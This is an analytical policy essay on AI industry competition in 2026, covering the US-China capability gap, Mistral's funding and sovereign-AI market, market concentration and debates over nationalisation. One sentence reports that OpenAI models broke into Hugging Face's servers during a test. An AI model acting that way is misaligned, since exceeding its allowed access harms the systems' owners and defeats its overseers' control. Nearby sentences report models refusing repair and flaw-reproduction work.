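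The House committees claim that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their main evidence is an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so the committees and Epoch AI disagree less about the size of the gap than about whether it is safe. Epoch AI gives some grounds for concern, noting that in a controlled test GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Neither Z.ai nor any government can recall the model the way Washington recalled Fable in June.

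All these figures probably understate the American companies' lead. They compare public releases, and a laboratory may have had a stronger model for months before releasing it. Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. When Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its staff's work, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open models struggled even with those.

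Even so, the gap is much smaller than the difference in computing power would suggest. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and the compute behind leading models grows about fivefold a year. If ability depended on compute alone, a sevenfold shortage would put a follower this far behind:

log 7.2 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.2 years, or about 15 months

The measured gaps are between three and seven months. The calculation is crude, because Chinese companies can rent machines abroad and no single American developer controls all the American compute. Smuggling may narrow the difference too. A senior US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which export rules barred from China. But much of the remaining difference must come from efficient engineering and the advantages of following. A follower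 can copy published methods, skip experiments that others have already run and, in some cases, distil their models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits Moonshot with competing against OpenAI and Anthropic with far fewer resources.

Chinese developers have built strong models despite chip controls, though the controls may well have kept them from building the best ones. The controls seem to have had a larger effect on sales. Chinese developers still earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, and a developer without enough chips cannot serve more customers, however good its model is. If training costs keep growing several-fold a year, the lack of revenue could eventually hold back the models too, unless Beijing pays for the training.

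## Mistral and government support for a smaller developer

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked at Meta. The company sells AI that European companies and governments can run on their own machines or in its European data centres. French public bodies buy from it, and public funds own some of its shares. When the US government restricts Mistral's American rivals, their foreign customers have a reason to look for a supplier closer to home.

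### Public and private money

The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, investing €1.3 billion for about 11 per cent of the shares. Samsung led the next round a year later. One of its partners was the roughly €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. Luxembourg and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, also invested, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

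| Date | Source of the money | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Share sale led by ASML | €1.7bn | Valuation of €11.7bn |
| March 2026 | Loans from seven banks | $830m | For 13,800 Nvidia chips in a data centre near Paris |
| July 2026 | Contract with Microsoft | Several billion dollars | Microsoft uses some of Mistral's computing power and gets no new shares |
| September 2026 | Share sale led by Samsung | €3bn | Valuation above €21bn |

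TIME (2026) reported that Mistral's annualized revenue reached $400 million in early 2026, about twenty times its level a year earlier. Mensch told French lawmakers that the company had 1,000 employees and a revenue target of €1 billion for the end of 2026, according to French Tech Journal.

The French state is a customer too. In January 2026, the armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Such an agreement sets the terms for later orders, so the ministry could end up spending a lot or a little. Numspot, a cloud company that a public investor helped to found, already worked with Mistral for the Caisse des Dépôts, a state-owned financial institution. According to LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026), Numspot announced a wider service in September for public bodies and regulated companies, designed to meet the French government's security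 standard for cloud computing. These orders may be worth more to Mistral than the fees they bring in, because a bank is more likely to trust software that the army uses.

### What customers pay for

In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, says that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for "business continuity" because they worry that a supplier of closed models can cut them off.

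An invented example shows when that worry is worth paying for. Suppose the best American model saves a French bank €10 million a year, and a weaker model under the bank's own control saves €7 million. Losing the American model overnight would cost the bank €30 million. The local model is the better choice if:

Yearly chance of losing access × €30 million > €10 million − €7 million

The chance has to be above 10 per cent a year, which is high for most banks. For a defence ministry that would lose €3 billion if a planning system failed in a crisis, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. A ministry can therefore have good reason to buy from Mistral even if it considers Washington a reliable ally.

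The bank can also, more cheaply, keep using the American model and hold a local one in reserve. Mistral earns much less from such a customer, and perhaps nothing. Its largest model, Large 4, is open-weight, and a company can use it commercially for free unless it offers the model to others as a service (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). Mistral has to earn its money from hosting, adapting and maintaining models, and many customers will want that help only if they use the model every day.

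### Whether Washington sent Mistral customers

Most of Mistral's twentyfold growth came before Trump's order against Anthropic in late February 2026, and the French armed forces had already signed their agreement with the company by then. Europeans were evidently worried about depending on American technology before the disputes in Washington.

The export order that took Fable offline in June gave them a concrete example. Stock used it to argue that nobody can cut off access once a model's weights are public. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also said that more and more customers want autonomy and control, according to 李's *微软再度加码欧洲AI布局，与Mistral签署"数十亿美元"数据中心合作协议*, a Chinese article that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Both men were selling products that offer such control, so their statements are weak evidence of how much demand grew. The Microsoft and Numspot deals followed the order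 within three months, but the companies may have been negotiating them long before.

Investors do not seem to have expected a large shift. Mistral's valuation rose by about 80 per cent in the year to September 2026. Anthropic's rose about eightfold between September 2025 and its share sale in November 2026, even though Washington had cut it off. The disputes probably strengthened Mistral's sales pitch, but only its sales in the second half of 2026 could show by how much.

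### How far Mistral is from the frontier

Mistral trained Large 4 over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own data centres, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Assuming that each chip could do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second and that Mistral achieved 40 per cent of that speed, the total was about:

4,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ calculations

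The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about 45 times as high. If Mistral used a faster, less precise number format, the ratio could be half that. A 45-fold difference is more than two years of growth at the industry's usual rate of fivefold a year.

The funding gap is just as wide. Qiaeru (2026) puts Mistral's total fundraising since 2023 at €5.7 billion, while Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May. The €3 billion from September would cover Anthropic's compute bill for about a month.

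Large 4 performs better than one would expect from these numbers. Mistral reports that it scored 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, level with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 but below Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which scored 60.9 per cent. Large 4 came tenth of 23 models in Artificial Analysis's independent index of general ability, behind the leading Chinese open models. Mistral also reports the highest score of any model on a test of reproducing and repairing software flaws, but Maier points out that several leading closed models score near zero on that test because they refuse the task.

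Mensch said on French radio in October that Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American leaders, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He could be right about particular skills. In three weeks of further training after the October preview, Large 4's Terminal-Bench score rose from 28 to 41 per cent. If Mistral used all 13,800 of its new chips for six months, it could put about ten times as much computing into its next model. But that would still be well below the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has already released, and would leave no chips at that site for customers.

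For now, Mistral competes in a separate market, for systems that customers control. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* similarly concluded in June that Mistral was clearly behind in language models but might find a market of its own. Mistral has strong competitors in that market too, including China's Z.ai. In July, engineers at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, needed help after OpenAI models broke into its servers during a test. Anthropic's models refused much of the work, so the engineers used an open model from Z.ai.

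Like the House committees, Stock warns customers against relying on Chinese models, and that warning may be decisive for a ministry or a bank. But Washington also cannot switch off Amazon's Ergo, an American alternative, once a customer has downloaded it. Mistral is therefore least likely to lose customers who want neither Chinese nor American software, or who want a European company to run the software for them.

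Mistral's costs are another weakness. The preview of Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. The final version produces 30 per cent less text than the preview on Terminal-Bench. If that reduction applies to other work and the price per token is the same, the final version would still cost nearly three times as much as those models.

### The European Union's computing centres

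European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. She spoke as EU leaders met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). She also said Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.

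At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, €30 billion would pay for a little over 0.9 gigawatts, or about 130 megawatts for each of the seven centres. Together they would be about the size of one very large American site. But even one would be much larger than the 10-megawatt cluster Mistral used to train Large 4.

Mistral's gain depends on who runs the centres and who can use them. It could rent machines at a subsidised price, or operate a centre and sell the capacity. But it also rents out its own computing power, and a subsidised centre nearby could take those customers. The centres may also open too late, because large sites take about two years to build and Mensch told French lawmakers that Europe had about two years before it lost the race.

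Other European countries may also object to paying for a French company. The French government sought European funding for Arcadia, a military AI programme that involves Mistral and the defence companies Thales and Safran. The request failed because the project seemed too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026), though the refusal may not be final.

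Mistral is expanding its computing capacity without waiting for the EU. It has reserved 96 megawatts at Fouju, near Paris, from early 2028. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) sets out plans for up to one gigawatt in Europe by 2030. By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt would cost nearly six times as much as Mistral has raised in total, which helps explain why it is forming a coalition to secure the capacity.

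### Remaining dependence on American companies

La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) points out that all the chips in Mistral's announced projects come from Nvidia. If the US government stopped sales of new chips to France, Mistral could not expand and would slowly fall further behind. But its installed chips would keep working, so its customers would have years to adapt, whereas Anthropic's customers had a few hours in June.

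Microsoft resells Mistral's models and has now become a major customer for its computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, suggests that Microsoft took no new shares because of earlier EU antitrust scrutiny of the partnership. Microsoft could still have a lot of influence over Mistral without them. A contract worth $2 billion over five years, at the low end of "multibillion-dollar", would bring in $400 million a year, as much as Mistral's annualized revenue in early 2026. Mistral would then depend heavily on Microsoft's business, and it could not use the chips serving Microsoft for research.

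Microsoft also competes for the same customers. Its Azure Local product lets a bank or hospital run AI models, including Mistral's, in its own building without a constant connection to the cloud. Mistral gains sales this way, but the customer still depends partly on an American supplier.

American investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Nvidia, own shares in Mistral. The main danger is that they might one day want to sell the company to a larger American one, since they cannot switch off its models. France can block foreign purchases of companies in sensitive fields, much as China did with Manus. This power protects public customers, but it could lower the price investors expect for their shares and make them less willing to fund Mistral.

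Mistral's ties to the French state carry a political risk. President Emmanuel Macron has made the company a symbol of French innovation, as FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) notes, but his term ends in 2027. His successor may care less about Mistral or prefer to spend public money elsewhere. TIME counted more than 100 large business customers, so Mistral could survive losing a few public ones. But if the French government stopped buying from Mistral, the company would find it harder to sell to foreign governments.

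### Whether to back a developer that is behind

Cohere, a Canadian company, also sells locally controlled AI to governments and businesses. In December 2024, the Canadian government promised it up to C$240 million towards computing power in Canada. Sacra's *Mistral Building Europe's Sovereign Stack* contrasts Cohere's focus on office software, which runs on customers' machines, with Mistral's combination of models, tools and data centres. Mistral's approach needs more capital than Cohere's, but gives it more to sell and more control over where its models run. If demand disappoints, Mistral will still have to pay for its buildings and chips.

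The best reason for a government to support such a company is to have an alternative. France can bargain with OpenAI as long as Mistral's models are good enough for most public work, even if OpenAI's are better. Foreign open-weight models also provide an alternative, but their developers can stop publishing new ones at any time. Mensch made a more ambitious economic argument when he told lawmakers that Europe should first win the profitable AI business and then use the income to build up its cloud industry. That works only if Mistral can charge high prices, which is difficult when strong Chinese models are free to download.

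The main risk of government support is that its cost keeps growing. If the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year, a government that pays €1 billion towards one today would have to pay about €12 billion for the same share two years later. The government could instead let Mistral fall further behind, but officials who had called the company a national champion would find that hard to admit. Public bodies might then have to use poor tools to justify the earlier spending.

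Governments can limit that risk by choosing what they pay for. A data centre with a good power connection can run any open-weight model, so it would remain useful if Mistral failed, while shares in the company could become worthless. Public contracts are also safer if they are short and let officials test Mistral against its competitors before renewing. But short contracts give Mistral less of the steady income that lenders want before they finance more chips.

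## What economists and policy writers expect the industry to become

France's support for Mistral makes most sense if the market would otherwise leave only a few companies able to build good models. Economists disagree about whether the market will become that concentrated. Rising costs favour the largest developers, but new companies have kept entering the market and prices have kept falling. Other writers think government force will matter more than economics, because they expect AI to become so powerful that no government would leave it in private hands.

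### The economic case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why the market could end up with very few developers. They use no formal model, and their argument has four main parts:

- Scale. The developer with the most customers can spread the cost of training most widely.
- Scope. Adapting one model to medicine, law or programming costs far less than training a separate model for each.
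- Scarce inputs. The leaders already have chips, data and experienced researchers. Newcomers have to pay people extra to leave them.
- Feedback. A laboratory with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and may pull further ahead each time.

They also worried about suppliers that build competing models and wrote that Microsoft could use its position to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI has since found other suppliers.

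The argument from scale depends on a race between costs and sales. If all developers are the same size, the market can support at most this many:

Number of developers = (1 − serving cost per dollar) × total revenue ÷ fixed cost of each developer

If serving costs take 40 cents of each dollar of revenue and each developer has fixed costs of $12 billion, a $100 billion market can support five developers. If fixed costs then rise 3.5-fold in a year, as training costs have done, the market can support only four developers if total revenue triples, or seven if it grows fivefold.

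Korinek and Vipra say they do not know whether revenue or compute spending will grow faster. Recently, revenue has grown faster: OpenAI and Anthropic together earned more than five times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year. By this test, the market had room for more developers than before. But the test assumes that developers share sales equally, and Anthropic took about 70 per cent of the increase.

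### The comparison with early digital platforms

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Those markets also began with a first mover, followed by a rush of competitors and years of heavy losses. Eventually most companies gave up, and the one or few that remained earned monopoly profits. The winners benefited from economies of scale and scope, network effects, user data, and customers' reluctance to switch.

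The comparison holds well for AI's costs but not for network effects. A social network becomes more useful when a friend joins, whereas a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing from other users. User data can improve a model but isn't the main source of its quality. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* adds that Google had far more search data than Microsoft by 2008, while the leading AI laboratories have a much smaller lead over open-weight models.

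Nobody could download a copy of Google's search engine and run it for a competitor, as companies now do with Kimi. A platform that had won its market could also keep its users with fairly modest improvements, whereas an AI developer has to replace its main product every few months. And governments were slow to act against the platforms, while the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best model off the market three days after its release. The history of platforms is therefore useful as a warning about how long fierce competition can last before it ends, but it doesn't help much in predicting who will win.

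### New entrants, falling prices and short-lived models

Korinek and Vipra revised their account of the market within about a year. Their first draft, in September 2023, described OpenAI as the single leader. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4. The think tank cep also found the market for models "notably more competitive than we anticipated".

Later data support the same conclusion. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines sales through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models by changing a line of code. The number of companies offering models there rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the number of developers offering the best performance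 available at some price rose from two to eight over three years. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026.

Customers do not necessarily choose the cheapest model when prices fall. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar ability, yet consistently handled less than 30 per cent of the text. The average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because they moved to better models as prices fell. Data from Microsoft's cloud also suggest that few firms divide much of their work among suppliers. Most firms that used several models still gave more than 90 per cent of their work to one.

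Leading models are replaced very quickly. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) followed individual model versions on OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026. A typical leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and kept only about 4 per cent after a year. Newer models from competitors took about four fifths of the lost share, and price cuts explained almost none of the loss.

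This describes products rather than companies, so it doesn't contradict the case for concentration. Zhang and colleagues also estimated that the skills and methods a developer carries into its next models lose roughly 40 to 50 per cent of their value a year, compared with 96 per cent for a version. A developer can therefore lose its lead and regain it within months if it can afford another model, but a small company that misses one release may not get another chance.

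OpenRouter also attracts customers who like to switch models. Its data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, and these companies probably switch more slowly. There is strong evidence that leading developers compete hard with one another, but the evidence on whether a newcomer could join them today is weaker.

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a business that adapts an established developer's AI model before a competitor arrives. In their mathematical model, the established developer finds it harder to keep the customer if the business can apply what it has learned to the competitor's AI model. Common technical standards could therefore help newcomers even if they didn't reduce the cost of training.

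*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts a market like the electricity grid, with many suppliers, near-identical prices and most of the benefit going to users. The comparison is awkward because, although many companies may generate electricity, usually only one owns the wires to a house, and a regulator limits what it can charge. Many AI developers could similarly come to depend on a few owners of chips and data centres. The OECD expects the risks from such bottlenecks to grow, even though it finds strong competition among models.

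### AI that helps to build better AI

The feedback loop could overturn all this evidence, because a leader that kept accelerating would soon be out of reach. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how strong it is. They asked when progress in AI would speed up by itself, without any more researchers or computing power. In their model, this happens if three effects multiplied together exceed one:

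Return to research effort × effect of better models on research effort × effect of better algorithms on models > 1

They estimated the first effect at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling each year. They put the third at 6.5, based on how test scores had risen with training compute. The second effect would then have to be about 0.15, meaning that each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model ability would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

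Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, so a fourfold improvement works out at about 9 per cent a point. The product is then:

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

Staff would have needed to become more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the reported fourfold gain is probably too high. But they also expect the effect to be growing, and they know very little about how laboratories divide their spending between people and computing. Their result is a reasonable estimate for mid-2026 but is much less informative about 2027.

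A leader could also pull ahead without reaching the threshold, just by having better research tools than its competitors. At present, developers can usually rent one another's public models, so the leader's advantage comes mainly from models it has not released. That advantage would grow if governments or developers kept the strongest models for selected partners for long periods. Rules meant to keep dangerous models away from attackers could then make it harder for other laboratories to catch up.

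### Whether a state would tolerate such a company

Korinek and Vipra warned that concentration in AI could give a company unprecedented power. Ben Thompson considered what a government would do about that power in *Anthropic and Alignment*, a Stratechery article he wrote days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

Thompson starts from Dario Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and takes it literally. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because nuclear weapons limit what even a superpower can do. If AI becomes as important, a company with the best models could build a power base that rivals the armed forces. In his view, laws would not protect the company, because they depend on someone strong enough to enforce them. Anthropic would have to accept a "subservient position", or the government would destroy it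 or remove Amodei.

Thompson agrees that current models are nowhere near that powerful. His argument is therefore a forecast about a future company, and a fairly convincing one, because few governments would ignore a private organisation that could defeat their army.

Thompson's argument works less well as an account of the 2026 dispute. Anthropic's two contractual limits did not give it command of any soldiers, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. More importantly, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the danger Thompson describes. If a model were as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, the company that held it would be a threat whatever its contract said, so OpenAI, which signed, would be as much of a threat as Anthropic.

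Thompson also leaves out the options between submission and destruction. A government can license a technology, inspect the companies that make it or pay for a second supplier. He calls for new laws and stronger oversight to deal with AI surveillance, which suggests that he does not think those two are the only options.

The economist Noah Smith reached a similar conclusion in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, although he calls Amodei a friend. He argues that a state must have a monopoly on force, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. He sees "no third option" besides overthrowing the state or submitting to it.

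Private contractors already build American missiles and run nuclear weapons laboratories. The state keeps its monopoly by owning the weapons and deciding when to use them, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline the work. AI is harder to control this way because the same model can plan an attack and repair a bank's software. Unlike a bomb, it has civilian customers who would suffer if the army took it away.

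Others defend the government on democratic grounds. Thompson quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. The technology writer Gruber (2026) read Thompson's essay as a case against rule by corporations, but complained that Congress was absent from the dispute. The journalist Nilay Patel called a passage in the essay a "full-throated case for fascism".

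Luckey's principle is sound for military decisions, but it does not imply that a supplier must sell its product for every use that is currently legal. If voters want the Pentagon to have the right to demand this, Congress can grant it by law, and courts can decide whether the law is constitutional.

### Property, contract and the rule of law

Dean Ball made the opposing case in *Clawed*, an essay of 2 March 2026 that Smith quotes at length. Ball had been the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, according to the Hoover Institution.

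Ball grants that private companies probably should not set policy limits on the military, and that the Pentagon may have been unwise to accept them. But it did accept them, under both Biden and Trump, and he argues that the rational response would have been to cancel the contract and explain why. In his view, by threatening the company's other business, the government told every investor in America, "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". Ball concludes that private property means little if the state can take it whenever it invokes national security.

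The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow* accepted that the Pentagon was free to reject Anthropic's conditions, and said it should have answered "no deal". Understanding AI called the worry about future interference reasonable, but it too recommended cancelling the contract and changing supplier.

Ball's conclusion about property is too broad. American law has long allowed the government to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation, and to compel companies to supply what defence requires. His argument about procedure is much stronger. Companies can enforce the conditions on those powers in court, whereas Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic had no legal basis.

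Ball and Thompson are also answering different questions. Ball judges what a government may do to a supplier over a contract, while Thompson predicts what it would do to a rival. Cancelling the contract completely settles a dispute with a supplier, but it would do nothing about a company whose model could defeat an army. A government would need to have made rules for that case in advance, and Ball's argument is a reason to apply them to everyone. One reader of Smith's essay pointed out that a Democratic administration could use the same designation against SpaceX or Palantir.

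### What would bring about soft nationalisation

Some writers had predicted growing state control well before 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have its own project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis expected officials to combine milder measures, such as oversight, security rules and contracts, and to add more as they became more worried. They thought a single takeover was unlikely.

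The Pentagon dispute also led to predictions of nationalisation. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said the industry would invite nationalisation if it took people's office jobs and also refused to help the military. According to *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*, Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department official, said the threats against Anthropic could be a first step towards partial nationalisation.

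| Writer | What would bring it about | What form it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Models close to superintelligence, and fear that China will steal them | A government project, with companies working for it |
| Cheng and Katzke, 2024 | Growing concern about national security | A mixture of controls, with full ownership as a last resort |
| Karp, 2026 | Lost office jobs together with refusal to serve the military | Nationalisation of the technology |
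| Smith, 2026 | A likelihood that AI will become a weapon of mass destruction | An attempt to seize control in some way |

Cheng and Katzke have predicted events most accurately so far. In 2026 the government used purchasing, export rules and pre-release tests, without owning any part of a leading developer. It did not wait for mass unemployment, so Karp's first condition seems unnecessary for this kind of control. Aschenbrenner's forecast still has time to come true.

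Government control also eased at times, however, since the export order and most of the other measures against Anthropic were short-lived. Soft nationalisation is also so broad a concept that almost any regulation could count as evidence for it. Governments supervise banks closely, but few people would say that they have nationalised them. A stricter test would be whether officials decide which models a company trains, who may use them and where the profits go. In June the government decided who could use two models, but it has not taken over decisions about training or profits.

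Companies may also ask the government to get involved. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* recounts that in October 2025, OpenAI proposed that the White House build infrastructure on which the government could run frontier AI without relying on hyperscalers such as Amazon and Microsoft. This would also give OpenAI a customer with its own data centres.

### One government-led project or several developers

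At the extreme, a government could merge the leading laboratories into one project, as the United States did with nuclear research in the Manhattan Project. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very powerful AI, examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It found that the effects on racing and security were uncertain but the danger of concentrated power was serious, and it leaned against a merger.

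Merging the American laboratories into one project would end the race among them and let them spend longer on testing. It would not end the race with China, and might make it worse if Beijing took the project as a sign that Washington wanted decisive superiority. The project would have more computing power than any one company, but Epoch AI's estimates of the developers' shares of the world's compute imply that it would have at most three to five times as much as OpenAI. Training compute usually grows fivefold a year, so pooling would put the project about a year ahead at best, and it could make that gain only once. It could use all of that compute only if it stopped serving the companies' customers, and it would lose the competitive pressure to work quickly.

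Security looks like the best argument for a merger, since one project has fewer doors to guard. Suppose each of three developers has a 10 per cent chance a year of losing its best model to a foreign spy, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses its model is:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent

A single project with a 10 per cent risk would be much safer than three developers that each have that risk, because their combined risk is about 27 per cent. But the project would hold the best work of all three, so spies would try harder to get in, and the advantage would disappear if its risk rose above 27 per cent. The government could also help the three developers separately. Cutting each one's risk to about 3.5 per cent would reduce the combined risk to roughly 10 per cent without a merger.

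A single secret project could improve safety or worsen it. Its researchers could share findings without worrying about antitrust law, and nobody would have to release a model early to keep customers. But outsiders often find problems a laboratory has missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable, and engineers at different companies can compare methods. In a secret project, a mistaken belief that a model was safe could last much longer, and there would be no second system built on different assumptions to compare it with.

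The hardest objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Cunningham and colleagues ask readers to imagine Anthropic or the US government with abilities vastly superior to everyone else's. Smith fears a world ruled by a few technology executives with their own superintelligent systems, and Thompson would rather trust the government than Amodei. A single project would end the executives' independent power, but whoever controlled it would face no domestic competitor. If the project reported to the president and worked in secret, Congress and the courts might not know enough to restrain it. With several developers, a president who wanted to misuse AI would need the cooperation of more people, and some of them might refuse in public, as Amodei did.

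Having several developers offers much less protection if one is far ahead or if they all depend on the same supplier. Outside inspectors and strong security would be useful whether the developers merge or stay separate, and a government can require both without deciding on a merger. It could also merge the developers later if competition became too dangerous. Splitting up a single project would be much harder, because the people in charge would have to agree to give up their power.
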